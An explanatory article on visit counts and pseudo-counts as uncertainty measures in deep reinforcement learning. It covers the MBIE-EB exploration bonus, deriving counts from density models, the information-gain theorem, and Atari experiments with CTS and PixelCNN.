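# Pseudo-counts and hashed visit counts as a measure of state uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning

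## Visit counts and what they say about an agent's knowledge

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. A visit count, written N, is the number of times some situation has occurred in the agent's data. In a small problem the agent can keep a table with one count per situation, and these counts roughly indicate how much it has left to learn about each one. For example, an agent in a maze learns very little about what lies behind each turning at a junction from two visits, but a good deal from two thousand.

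Deep reinforcement learning replaces tables with neural networks so that agents can work from game screens, camera images or the joint angles of a robot. Such data almost never repeat exactly, so a table of visit counts becomes useless. A pseudo-count, written N̂, is an estimated count in which a visit to one situation also counts toward similar ones. Some researchers derive it from a model that assigns probabilities to images, others from a hash function that reduces each image to a short binary code. Researchers first used pseudo-counts as rewards for exploring, and later as penalties that discourage an agent from entering situations its data do not cover. *Count Counts* (2025) applies the exploration reward to language models that learn to reason.

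### States, actions and values

The formal setting is the Markov decision process. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021) give its standard form in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*. At each time step, the agent is in a state s and picks an action a. The environment then returns a numerical reward and moves to a next state s′. The reward and next state may be random, but their probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions.

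The aim is a high return, meaning the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which here is 10. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy, and the Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. For the best policy the Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

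Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

R(s, a) is the average reward for the pair, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in s′, the sum runs over next states and the maximum over next actions. An agent that knew R and T could simply solve this equation, but a learning agent has to estimate both from its own visits, and it will have visited some pairs far more often than others.

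### Why uncertainty shrinks with the square root of N

More visits to a state reduce only some of an agent's uncertainty. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) considers an observer who has seen a coin land n heads and n tails. If the observer began with no opinion about the coin's bias (a uniform prior), the standard deviation of their belief about that bias is 0.22 after two flips, 0.05 after a hundred and 0.016 after a thousand. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data and shrinks as data accumulates. With heads as 1 and tails as 0, the standard deviation of the next flip is 0.5 however long the observer watches. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment itself. Osband and colleagues hold that only epistemic uncertainty should drive exploration. An agent that confused the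 two might keep flipping a fair coin forever to try to predict it better.

A visit count tracks the epistemic part of uncertainty. The average of N independent rewards, each with standard deviation σ, has a standard deviation of σ/√N, so reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many visits. For rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a confidence interval that doesn't depend on σ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) of the observed average. At 95 per cent confidence, that margin is 0.43 after 10 visits, 0.14 after 100 and 0.043 after 1,000.

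Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, built an exploration algorithm on this margin and called it MBIE-EB, for model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus. It solves a Bellman equation with one extra term:

Q̃(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) max Q̃(s′, a′) + β / √N(s, a)

R̂ is the average reward the agent has received for the pair, and T̂(s′ | s, a) is the fraction of visits to the pair that led to s′. The last term is the exploration bonus, which is large for pairs the agent has rarely tried and is scaled by the constant β. The bonus makes Q̃ a deliberately optimistic Q-value, and the agent always takes the action with the highest Q̃. Because Q̃ appears on both sides of the equation, a bonus also raises the values of earlier pairs that lead to it. If the route is certain, a bonus three steps away raises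 the current Q̃ by γ³ times its size, so the agent plans routes to pairs it has rarely tried. The bonus has no finite value at N = 0. In MBIE, the parent algorithm, Strehl and Littman give untried pairs the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ).

They proved that MBIE-EB is PAC-MDP ("probably approximately correct" in Markov decision processes). With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy is within ε of optimal on all but a limited number of time steps, and the limit grows only polynomially with the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). The proof needs

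β = (1/(1 − γ)) √(ln(2|S||A|m/δ)/2)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and m is a cap on how many visits per pair the algorithm uses. This is Hoeffding's margin again, stretched to cover values as large as 1/(1 − γ) and widened further so that it can hold for every pair at once.

The resulting bonus is very large. With 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.1 and, for illustration, m = 1,000, β is about 28, even though no true value exceeds 10. Strehl and Littman used values of β between 0.01 and 0.05 in their experiments, according to *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (Ali Taïga, Courville and Bellemare, 2018). *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) argues that PAC-MDP algorithms in general tend to explore far too much, and that researchers who tune them until they work give up the guarantee.

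The bonus must also not shrink too fast. Kolter and Ng proved in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* (2009) that no algorithm can be PAC-MDP if its bonus stays below β/N^p for some p greater than 1/2, which rules out a bonus of β/N. Their counterexample is a slot machine with two arms. The first arm pays 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. The second pays slightly less than 3/4 every time, and the agent knows this. The error in the first arm's average has a standard deviation of 0.43/√N. A bonus of 1/N drops below that at the sixth pull and is less than a quarter of it by the hundredth. An unlucky streak can then push the first arm's average plus its bonus below the second arm's payoff. The agent switches to the second arm, gathers no more data on the first and never discovers its mistake. Kolter and Ng put the probability of this above 15 per cent; with β = 1, their formula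 applies to a gap between the arms of about 0.05.

Their own algorithm nevertheless uses a bonus of β/(1 + N). They showed that on all but a polynomial number of steps it comes close to the best policy available to an agent that starts from given prior beliefs and plans over a finite horizon. It also earned more reward than MBIE-EB on a five-state test problem with β tuned for both, though they warn that such a small problem is not a rigorous evaluation. The theoretical value of β for that problem was 72, but 2.5 worked best. The worst-case guarantee requires the square root, but a practitioner who does not need that guarantee may well do better with a greedier method.

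### When nearly every count is zero

All of this assumes that states recur. An image of only ten by ten black or white pixels has about 10³⁰ possible forms, and a real number read from a sensor practically never comes up twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* that N is almost always zero in large domains, so the agent cannot use it to judge how new a state is. They give the example of the Atari game Freeway, where the player steers a chicken across a busy road. The chicken may reach the far side a thousand times, but the cars are in different positions each time. A person would call this one event, while an exact count would record mostly unrelated states with one visit each.

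An estimator therefore needs a rule for which states to treat as similar, and its count depends on that rule. Suppose an agent has visited the positions 0.12, 0.14, 0.15 and 0.61 on a line and now stands at 0.13. The exact count for 0.13 is 0. Dividing the line into cells, starting from zero, gives a count of 1 with cells of width 0.02, 3 with cells of width 0.1, and 4 with a single cell of width 1. The four visits don't determine which count is right. That depends on whether rewards and transitions at 0.12 and 0.61 resemble those at 0.13, which the agent has yet to learn.

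Ali Taïga and colleagues showed that when MBIE-EB runs on groups of states, the number of poor steps in the bound depends on the number of groups instead of the number of states, which can make it much smaller. However, the grouping limits how good the learned policy can be, and on some problems the policy never becomes optimal. Where values are a linear function of known features, theorists replace counts with confidence sets in feature space, as *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes, and the features then determine which states are treated as similar.

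### Three uses of a low count, and two ways to get it wrong

An agent using MBIE-EB seeks out states with low counts, which makes sense while it is free to experiment and mistakes do little harm. In offline reinforcement learning, where the agent must learn a policy from a fixed dataset, a low count is a reason to keep away, because the estimated value of a rarely recorded action may be badly wrong. Designers then subtract a count penalty from the reward or the value, aiming for a lower confidence bound, a figure the true value probably exceeds. *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces how pseudo-counts went from encouraging exploration to discouraging it.

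The agent can also stop and ask for help, handing the decision to a person or a simpler controller. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) uses a related benchmark, a set of grid puzzles on which agents reach the top score only if they turn down the tasks they cannot perform. These agents use a different kind of uncertainty estimate, but a threshold on a count could serve the same purpose.

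The estimated count can be higher than the true number of visits (an overcount), which makes an unfamiliar state look familiar, or lower (an undercount), which makes a familiar state look new.

Overcounting harms exploration more than undercounting does. If an agent has visited a state 4 times and the estimator returns 100, the bonus falls from β/2 to β/10, and the agent may leave before it finds what is there. In Ali Taïga and colleagues' analysis, an estimator that consistently returns a quarter of the true count doubles the bonus and quadruples the bound on poor steps, an outcome they call "rather mild". With overcounts, exploration can fail altogether. When their formula is applied to the 100-state example above, an overcount of 11 per cent everywhere lowers the guaranteed probability of success from 90 per cent to about 70, and an overcount of 25 per cent removes the guarantee. This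 is a worst-case bound, and real agents may do better. An undercount also tends to correct itself, since it leads to extra visits that raise the estimate. Nothing similar corrects an overcount, because the agent has stopped visiting the state. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest a larger β, which protects against overcounts but leads to more wasted visits.

Count errors have different effects when the bonus becomes a penalty. If the same 4 visits are misread as 100, the penalty is a fifth of its proper size, and the agent is free to act on a value estimate based on four samples. This is dangerous because a policy that maximises predicted return tends to find the places where the prediction is too high, a point *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes about learned models of the environment. An overcount can make an exploring agent miss a discovery, but it leaves a cautious agent unprotected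 against these overestimates. An undercount makes an exploring agent revisit states needlessly, while a cautious agent loses reward by passing over good actions that its data cover well. If the dataset is fixed, neither error corrects itself.

### One model or several

Counts have a well-established rival. Designers can train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and treat their disagreement as the uncertainty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the usual formula for M networks f₁ to f_M that predict what the environment will do next:

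u(s, a) = (1/M) Σ ‖f_m(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖²

where μ is the average of their predictions. The networks agree where data have pinned them down and drift apart elsewhere. Training costs M times as much as for one network and every prediction takes M passes, as *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes, while still ranking such ensembles as the empirical state of the art for uncertainty in large models. M need not be large. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports experiments with 5, 7 or 10 networks and no appreciable gain beyond 10. Even so, five copies of a large network are a real expense, and a pseudo-count needs only one extra model.

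The two methods can also measure different things, since an ensemble of Q-networks measures disagreement about value and a count records how often the agent has been somewhere. The number of models, however, matters less than it appears to. In *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a single network that learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random one, with its remaining error serving as a novelty signal. They proved that for infinitely wide networks the expected squared error equals, up to a constant factor, the variance of an ensemble. Real networks have finite width, but the result suggests that a single model can match an ensemble when both address the same question.

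A visit count measures how familiar an agent is with a state, not how accurately it can estimate the state's value. An agent may have a good estimate for a state it has never visited, or a poor one for a state it has visited often. Osband and colleagues use a problem in which the reward of an option is a weighted sum of its features plus noise of standard deviation 1. If an agent has tried the options with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) a hundred times each but has never tried (1, 1), it can add the two estimated weights to predict the expected reward of (1, 1) with a standard error of 0.14. A count-based bonus would still encourage the agent to try (1, 1), even though it already largely knows the expected reward.

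The opposite case, in which a familiar state has an uncertain value, matters more for safety. Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues describe a chain of states where all the data come from an agent that always took action a. They then consider a policy that takes the untried action b at the third state. The first two states are as familiar as the data can make them, but their values under the new policy are unknown because they depend on what happens after b. They call measures that depend only on the present state "myopic" and include pseudo-counts among them. MBIE-EB avoids the problem in small tables by carrying the bonus backwards through the Bellman equation. This is harder with neural networks. The methods that do it give an upper bound on the uncertainty in value, but it remains open how tight that bound is and how to stop an approximating network from underestimating it.

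## Deriving a count from a density model

A density model learns from the states seen so far to assign a probability to every possible state, including states that have never occurred. Bellemare and colleagues worked out how to turn these probabilities into a visit count.

Their example is a commuter who has just moved to a large city. Each morning at the station she notes the weather (sun or rain), the time (early or late) and the crowd (busy or quiet). The first of ten mornings is sunny, late and quiet, and the other nine are rainy, early and busy, so she has never seen a morning that is sunny, late and busy. If her density model treats the three features as independent and multiplies their frequencies, it gives this new combination a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009, while a table of counts would give it zero.

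Multiplying this probability by the number of mornings gives an estimate of 0.09 visits. Bellemare and colleagues call this the naive pseudo-count and reject it because a model's probabilities need not have any simple relationship to the number of observations. A neural network's output, for instance, also depends on how fast the network learns. They instead measure how much the probability changes when the model trains on the state once more.

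### Two equations in two unknowns

Let ρ(s) be the probability the model gives state s now, and ρ′(s) the probability it would give s after one more training step on s. Bellemare and colleagues call ρ′(s) the recoding probability, a name taken from data compression, where more probable symbols get shorter codes. They then treat both numbers as if they came from a table that held N̂ visits to s out of n̂ visits in total, with the extra training step adding one visit to each:

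ρ(s) = N̂(s) / n̂

ρ′(s) = (N̂(s) + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

The first equation gives N̂ = ρn̂. Putting that into the second gives n̂ = (1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ), and therefore

N̂(s) = ρ(s)(1 − ρ′(s)) / (ρ′(s) − ρ(s))

If the density model is a table of frequencies, the formula returns the true count. For example, a state that has occurred 3 times in 10 observations has probability 3/10, and one more visit would raise that to 4/11. The numerator is 3/10 × 7/11, or 21/110, the denominator is 4/11 − 3/10, or 7/110, and the ratio is 3. One more visit hardly changes the probability of a familiar state, so the denominator is small and the count is large.

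For the commuter's new combination, ρ′ is (2/11)² × (10/11), or about 0.030, and N̂ is about 0.41, more than four times the naive figure. The implied total n̂ is 46, although she has made only ten observations. The total also varies by state, and is about 11 for the combination of rain, early and busy.

A pseudo-count generalises the way its density model does, even when that is wrong, as the rest of the commuter's table shows. By the same arithmetic, "rain, early, busy" gets a pseudo-count of 8.1 after nine real visits. "Sun, late, quiet" gets 0.20 after one real visit, half the pseudo-count of a combination she has never met. The independence assumption causes this reversal. Busy mornings are common, so the model treats any state with a busy station as fairly familiar, and it does not record that sun, late and quiet once occurred together.

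The two equations also don't determine how N̂ grows relative to N over long runs. That depends on how the model learns, and the limiting ratio of N̂ to N that Bellemare and colleagues derive need not be 1.

### Prediction gain

The probability of an image is awkward to handle directly. A small greyscale image of 42 by 42 pixels has 1,764 of them, and if a model predicted each with probability 0.5, the whole image would have a probability of about 10⁻⁵³¹, too small for a computer's standard number format. Programs therefore work with logarithms. Bellemare and colleagues define the prediction gain as the rise in a state's log-probability after the extra training step:

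PG(s) = log ρ′(s) − log ρ(s)

When ρ′ is close to zero, the factor 1 − ρ′ in the formula for N̂ is close to 1 and can go. What remains is ρ/(ρ′ − ρ), which equals

N̂(s) ≈ 1 / (exp(PG(s)) − 1)

This approximation equals the exact value divided by 1 − ρ′, so it overcounts. For the state that occurred 3 times in 10, it gives 4.7 instead of 3, but if the 3 visits were out of 10,000, it would give 3.001. Bellemare and colleagues use English text as an example, where the most frequent word, "the", makes up only 4.7 per cent of all words. The approximation would overstate its count by about 5 per cent. Most states in a large problem are much rarer than that, so the error for them would be smaller.

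Some earlier exploration methods rewarded the agent for the raw change in probability, ρ′ − ρ. This mixes up how new a state is with how common it is. In both cases above, the state has three visits, but the raw change is more than 600 times larger when those visits are out of 10 than out of 10,000. The pseudo-count divides the change by ρ, which removes nearly all of that difference.

### When the probability fails to rise

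The derivation needs a model whose probability for a state never falls when it trains on that state, so that ρ′(s) ≥ ρ(s) for every state and every history. Bellemare and colleagues call such a model learning-positive. A table of frequencies is always learning-positive, but a neural network may not be. Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) attribute negative prediction gains, where the state's probability falls, to training steps that overshoot in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*.

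If the probability in the ten-observation example fell from 0.3 to 0.29, the formula would return a count of about −21, and a bonus that divides by the square root of the count would not be a real number. If the probability stayed at 0.3, the count would be infinite and the bonus zero, even if the agent had met the state only once. A very small rise also inflates the count and shrinks the bonus. The count is about 210 if the probability rises to 0.301, and about 2,100 if it rises to 0.3001. A model that learns too slowly therefore overcounts, which harms exploration more than undercounting does.

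The pseudo-count is zero only when ρ is zero. If ρ is less than 1 but the recoding probability is exactly 1, the two equations contradict each other and no pseudo-count exists. Bellemare and colleagues attribute such cases to badly behaved density models and assume they do not occur.

Ostrovski and colleagues list two more conditions that the 2016 method relies on. The model must train on each state exactly once, in the order the agent meets them, and its learning must slow in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations. A table meets the second condition automatically, since the thousandth observation shifts its frequencies by about a thousandth. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), a survey, attributes the difficulty of approximating pseudo-counts in practice to much the same conditions and to the need for a powerful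 density model.

### The information-gain theorem

Bellemare and colleagues connected visit counts, which come from reinforcement learning theory, with a separate line of research on intrinsic motivation. Researchers in that area study agents that explore out of something like curiosity, and often measure what the agents learn by information gain.

Their theorem concerns a mixture model, which holds a collection of candidate density models and predicts with a weighted average of them. After each observation, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the candidates that had given that observation a high probability. The information gain IG(s) is the size of the shift that one more observation of s would cause. Formally, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new weights w′ and the old weights w, which is the sum of w′ log(w′/w) over all candidates. The theorem states that for every s

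IG(s) ≤ PG(s) ≤ 1 / N̂(s)

Suppose a mixture has two candidate models with equal weights, one giving s a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. The mixture gives s a probability of 0.5. One observation of s changes the weights to 0.9 and 0.1 and raises the mixture's probability of s to 0.82. The information gain is then 0.37, the prediction gain 0.49 and the inverse pseudo-count 3.56.

To prove the left inequality, Bellemare and colleagues use Bayes' rule to rewrite the mixture's probabilities in terms of its weights. The prediction gain then equals the information gain plus a second divergence, between the weights after one extra observation of s and the weights after two. This second divergence is 0.13 in the example. A divergence is never negative, so the prediction gain cannot be smaller than the information gain. This proof assumes that each candidate's probability for s stays fixed.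 If the candidates also learn, the prediction gain includes a third term, the average increase in their log-probabilities for s, and the inequality still holds as long as that average is not negative.

The right inequality follows from rearranging the formula for the pseudo-count:

1 / N̂(s) = (exp(PG(s)) − 1) / (1 − ρ′(s))

Dividing by 1 − ρ′, which is at most 1, cannot make the right-hand side smaller, and exp(x) − 1 is never less than x. This half of the theorem holds for any learning-positive model whose recoding probability is below 1, whether or not it is a mixture.

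The theorem is most useful for states with high counts. A pseudo-count of 100 guarantees an information gain of at most 0.01, so the density model can learn almost nothing more from that state. A low pseudo-count does not guarantee a large information gain. In the two-candidate example the inverse count is nearly ten times the information gain, so an agent that sought out states with low counts might learn little from them. Bellemare and colleagues conclude from the theorem that an agent that maximises information gain also maximises a lower bound on the inverse pseudo-count. This is weaker than maximising the inverse count itself, which can be large where the lower bound is small.

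The information gained is also only about the density model, which describes which states tend to occur. An agent could learn all of it and still know nothing about rewards or the effects of its actions. The theorem also does not show that an agent with a pseudo-count bonus will find a good policy. Kolter and Ng had proved such a guarantee for a 1/N bonus in small problems, and Bellemare and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that something similar holds for pseudo-counts. Their main experiments instead use an inverse square root, as MBIE-EB does. According to the 2022 survey, no known work has directly maximised the information gain of a density model.

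### A density model for Atari frames

Bellemare and colleagues tested the method on Atari 2600 games, where the agent sees only the screen. Their density model for Atari frames, called CTS, derives from work on data compression. *Context Tree Switching* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2012) introduced a method that predicts the next bit of a sequence from the bits before it by mixing the predictions of many simple models. *Skip Context Tree Switching* (Bellemare, Veness and Talvitie, 2014) extended the method to models that can skip irrelevant parts of the context, which helps with images.

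The density model first shrinks each frame from 210 by 160 coloured pixels to 42 by 42 pixels in eight shades of grey. Each of the 1,764 positions has its own small predictor, which estimates the probability of the pixel's shade from the pixel to its left and the three nearest pixels in the row above. The predictor may use all, some or none of these four pixels. The probability of the frame is the product of the 1,764 pixel probabilities.

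CTS was already a crude image model by 2016, as Bellemare and colleagues acknowledge. They chose it because its predictors work by counting and so learn very quickly, while a neural network needs many more examples. Ostrovski and colleagues add that CTS can compute the prediction gain quickly without altering the model, whereas finding ρ′ normally means training the model on a frame and then undoing the change.

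### The Freeway and Pitfall! tests

Before giving pseudo-counts to a learning agent, Bellemare and colleagues checked whether they behaved like visit counts. They used Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road, and ran a fixed script that pressed down for 250,000 frames and up for 250,000, then repeated both phases, for one million frames in total. The chicken can reach the top of the screen only while the script presses up. They compared the pseudo-counts of frames in which the chicken reached the top with those of frames in which it stood at the start.

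The pseudo-count for the top was almost zero until the first crossing and stayed below the one for the start position throughout. This order matches the actual visits, since by the end the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the top 1,285 times. During the second period of pressing down, the pseudo-count for the top rose slowly although the chicken never went there. Bellemare and colleagues attribute this to structure shared by the two kinds of frame, since most of the picture is the same wherever the chicken stands.

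In a second test, an agent played the jungle game Pitfall! by pressing buttons at random for a million frames. It entered the area to the right of the starting screen in irregular bursts, and the average pseudo-count for that area grew with each visit.

In both games the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the real counts. Rescaling the bonus would correct for this only if the fraction were the same for every state, and Bellemare and colleagues warn that the ratio between two states' pseudo-counts need not match the ratio between their real counts. The tests therefore support the pseudo-counts' order and growth over time, for a few hand-picked events, but give little reason to trust the size of the pseudo-counts.

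### From count to reward

The bonus that Bellemare and colleagues added to the game's own reward was

0.05 / √(N̂(s) + 0.01)

They chose the factor 0.05 after trying a few values. Adding 0.01 to the pseudo-count keeps the bonus finite when the count is zero. An entirely new frame earns 0.5, a frame with a pseudo-count of 1 earns about 0.05, and one with a pseudo-count of 100 earns 0.005. Since the agent's rewards were clipped between −1 and 1, a new frame could earn half as much as the largest possible game reward. Unlike the bonus in MBIE-EB, this one depends only on the state, not on the action.

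The agent was a version of the deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates Q-values with a neural network and trains on past experiences sampled from memory. It computed each experience's bonus once, when storing the experience, so the bonus stayed the same even after many later visits to similar frames. Recomputing the bonus each time the agent trained on the experience gave somewhat better results but took more computing time.

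For the main experiment, the researchers searched the 60 games of the Arcade Learning Environment, a standard test suite, for ones in which ε-greedy exploration (occasionally taking a random action) is clearly inefficient. From these they selected five in which a neural network could represent the values and CTS could represent the frames reasonably well, and they ran five trials on each. This selection favors the method, so the results are weak evidence about games whose images CTS models poorly.

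Montezuma's Revenge was the hardest of the five games. To leave the first room, the player must climb ladders, dodge a creature, fetch a key and carry it back to a door, and random button presses almost never achieve this. Each of the game's three levels has 24 rooms. After 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus had visited 15 rooms and the agent without it had visited 2. The researchers read the room number from the game's memory, which the agent could not see. The agent with the bonus had an average score of 2,461 after 50 million frames and 3,439 after 100 million, higher than any previously published result.

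### Sixty games with A3C

Bellemare and colleagues also added the bonus to A3C, an agent that trains a policy directly while 16 copies of it play in parallel, and ran it on all 60 games for 200 million frames. They counted a game as a failure if the agent scored no more than 150 per cent of the score from random play. A3C failed on 15 games without the bonus and on 10 with it. Two of those 10, Double Dunk and Ice Hockey, were games on which it failed only with the bonus. Their appendix names only 14 of the 15 games on which plain A3C failed. The missing one is probably Montezuma's Revenge, where plain A3C averaged 0.06 points.

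The scores themselves are more mixed than the count of failures. These averages come from the version of the games in which the previous action sometimes repeats at random:

| Game | A3C | A3C with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0 | 27 |
| Enduro | 0 | 749 |
| Kangaroo | 47 | 5,476 |
| Zaxxon | 121 | 7,956 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.06 | 143 |
| Venture | 0 | 0 |
| Time Pilot | 7,417 | 3,816 |
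| H.E.R.O. | 32,613 | 15,077 |
| Up and Down | 34,363 | 8,706 |

In a three-way comparison with DQN, plain A3C had the best score on 26 games and A3C with the bonus on 24. With the bonus, the agent made progress in several games where it had been stuck near zero, but scored considerably lower in others where it had been doing well.

The score on Montezuma's Revenge is low partly because the agent treated each lost life as the end of an episode in these runs. When Bellemare and colleagues dropped that rule but kept the count the same, the average score rose from 143 to 1,127.

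The researchers used the same agent to compare bonuses of 1/√N̂, 1/N̂ and the prediction gain itself with no bonus. Prediction gain did best early on, but the three bonuses were level by 50 million frames. By 200 million frames, 1/√N̂ was ahead of both prediction gain and no bonus. The researchers think prediction gain leads to too little exploration, which would fit the theorem, where it is the smaller quantity. They suspect 1/N̂ did poorly because it shrinks too abruptly, but say this needs more experiments.

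### The mixed Monte Carlo update

The DQN agent's update rule was also unusual. Ordinary Q-learning moves Q(s, a) towards a one-step target, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The effect of a reward therefore moves back one step per update, and a bonus fifty steps away needs at least fifty updates, in the right order, to affect the current choice. By then further visits may have shrunk the bonus. Bellemare and colleagues gave the one-step target a weight of 0.9 and gave the remaining 0.1 to the Monte Carlo return, the discounted sum of all rewards and bonuses the agent collected in the rest of the episode. With this mixed Monte Carlo update, a distant bonus directly affects the targets for all earlier states in the episode.

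It is a confound because it improves scores by itself. Bellemare and colleagues report that the version of their agent that used it did markedly better than the ordinary version on almost all Atari games. Without it, the agent with the bonus still explored much more of Montezuma's Revenge than the one with no bonus, but its value estimates soon became unreliable and its score collapsed. So the pseudo-count alone cannot account for the record score, though the wider exploration does seem to come from the bonus.

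A year later, Ostrovski and colleagues tested the effects of the bonus and the mixed update by training DQN with both, with either one and with neither. Their bonus came from a neural density model called PixelCNN. The mixed update accounted for most or all of the improvement in Bank Heist and Time Pilot, but also for most of the harm in Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout. In the hardest games with sparse rewards, neither helped significantly on its own, but DQN progressed rapidly with both.

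A stronger agent can perform well without the mixed update. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) added the CTS bonus to Rainbow, a successor to DQN that uses several steps of rewards before relying on an estimated value. Over five runs of 200 million frames, it averaged close to 5,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, about the same as with newer bonuses. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise found little difference between bonuses on the standard version of this game.

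The advantage did not carry over to other games. On the six other games that Bellemare and colleagues had classed as hard with sparse rewards, Taïga and colleagues saw no visible gain from any bonus over ε-greedy exploration, which was clearly better on Gravitar. On a set of five mostly easy games, the CTS bonus lowered the score on all but Seaquest. Neither tuning the bonus on other games nor training for a billion frames changed the overall result. The six games had been classed as hard because DQN failed on them with ε-greedy exploration, but Rainbow does not. An earlier workshop paper by the same group, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), suggests that progress on such games may come more from better ways of tracing rewards back to the actions that earned them than from the bonuses.

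## Neural and feature-space density models

Ostrovski and colleagues replaced CTS, a crude image model, with PixelCNN to test whether a better model would improve the agent's exploration. PixelCNN is a neural network that predicts an image row by row, each pixel from those before it. Unlike CTS, it is convolutional, so it applies the same weights at every position, and what it learns about a shape in one corner carries over to the others.

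### Where theory and training conflict

The pseudo-count formula requires a model that trains once on each frame, in order, and whose prediction gain (PG) is never negative and shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of frames so far. If a frame makes up a fixed share of the agent's experience, its true count grows in proportion to n. The pseudo-count is roughly 1/PG when the gain is small, so it grows at the same rate only if the gain shrinks as 1/n.

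Neural networks usually train under very different conditions. Programmers train them on minibatches, which are small random samples from a large and varied store, because a network that trains on a long run of similar frames tends to forget earlier ones. They choose the learning rate, the size of each training step, to make the network fit well, and changing it to suit the theory can make the fit worse. Speed also matters, because the agent needs a prediction gain for every frame, and each one takes two evaluations of the network and one training step.

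### The repairs

To make the network fast enough, Ostrovski and colleagues cut it to two residual blocks (groups of layers) with 16 feature maps each, compared with 15 blocks of 128 in the standard PixelCNN. The smaller network takes the same input as CTS.

They trained the network on each frame once, as it arrived, instead of using minibatches. On frames from Freeway, the network learned about equally well and as stably whether it trained on the frames in their original order, in a shuffled order or on random draws. Training in order also saves work, because the step that measures the prediction gain also trains the model, so the program never has to undo it.

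The learning rate was harder to reconcile with the theory. The researchers trained the network on a million frames of random play with a constant rate, a rate falling as 1/n and a rate falling as 1/√n. A constant rate of 0.001 and a rate of 0.1/√n gave the best fit, and they chose the constant rate because it was less sensitive to its starting value. With a constant rate, however, the prediction gain never dies away as the theory requires. They therefore multiplied the gain itself by 0.1/√n. They also replaced any negative gain with zero. The resulting pseudo-count is

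N̂(s) = 1 / (exp(0.1 n^(−1/2) max(PG(s), 0)) − 1)

Only the outer form, 1/(exp(·) − 1), comes from the theory. The researchers chose the exponent −1/2 because it gave the best exploration on hard games such as Montezuma's Revenge, and informally chose the factor 0.1 because it worked across many games. Results changed little when they varied that factor by one or two orders of magnitude. The floor at zero is a workaround that gives no bonus to a frame whose probability falls, however new the frame is.

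The multiplier also depends on the total number of frames, not on visits to the state. A state with a raw gain of 1 has a pseudo-count of about 1,000 after 10,000 frames. If its raw gain is still 1 after a million frames, its pseudo-count is about 10,000, whether or not the agent has revisited the state. The formula can therefore usefully rank states at any one moment, but its output is hard to interpret as a number of visits.

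### PixelCNN against CTS

Ostrovski and colleagues added each bonus to DQN separately and compared the two agents on 57 Atari games. The PixelCNN agent had the higher maximum score in 52 games. It also had the larger area under the learning curve, which also reflects how fast the agent learns, in 51. The comparison is fair because both agents used the mixed Monte Carlo update. Comparing either agent with plain DQN is less fair, since plain DQN did not use that update.

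The scores below are for the seven games that Bellemare and colleagues classed as hard with sparse rewards. The scores for the two bonuses are maximums over 150 million frames, averaged over three runs. The scores for plain DQN come from an earlier publication.

| Game | DQN | DQN with CTS bonus | DQN with PixelCNN bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 30.8 | 31.7 | 31.7 |
| Gravitar | 473 | 498 | 859 |
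| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 3,706 | 2,514 |
| Pitfall! | −286 | 0 | 0 |
| Private Eye | 147 | 8,359 | 15,807 |
| Solaris | 3,483 | 2,864 | 5,502 |
| Venture | 163 | 82 | 1,356 |

The better image model produced its clearest gains on Private Eye and Venture. It did not outperform the weaker model on Montezuma's Revenge, the game that had made pseudo-counts famous.

PixelCNN's prediction gains were smaller than those of CTS and varied less from one frame to the next, but peaked more sharply at rare events. The researchers think this is why its bonus did less harm in easy games. To isolate the effect of convolution, they built a version of CTS that shares one predictor across all positions. On two games with frequent rewards, Q*bert and Zaxxon, this version did about as little harm as PixelCNN, while ordinary CTS slowed the agent down or held it back. On Gravitar, Private Eye and Venture, it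 did no better than ordinary CTS. Convolution seems to account for much of the reduced harm but not for the gains in hard games, which the researchers attribute to PixelCNN's greater accuracy.

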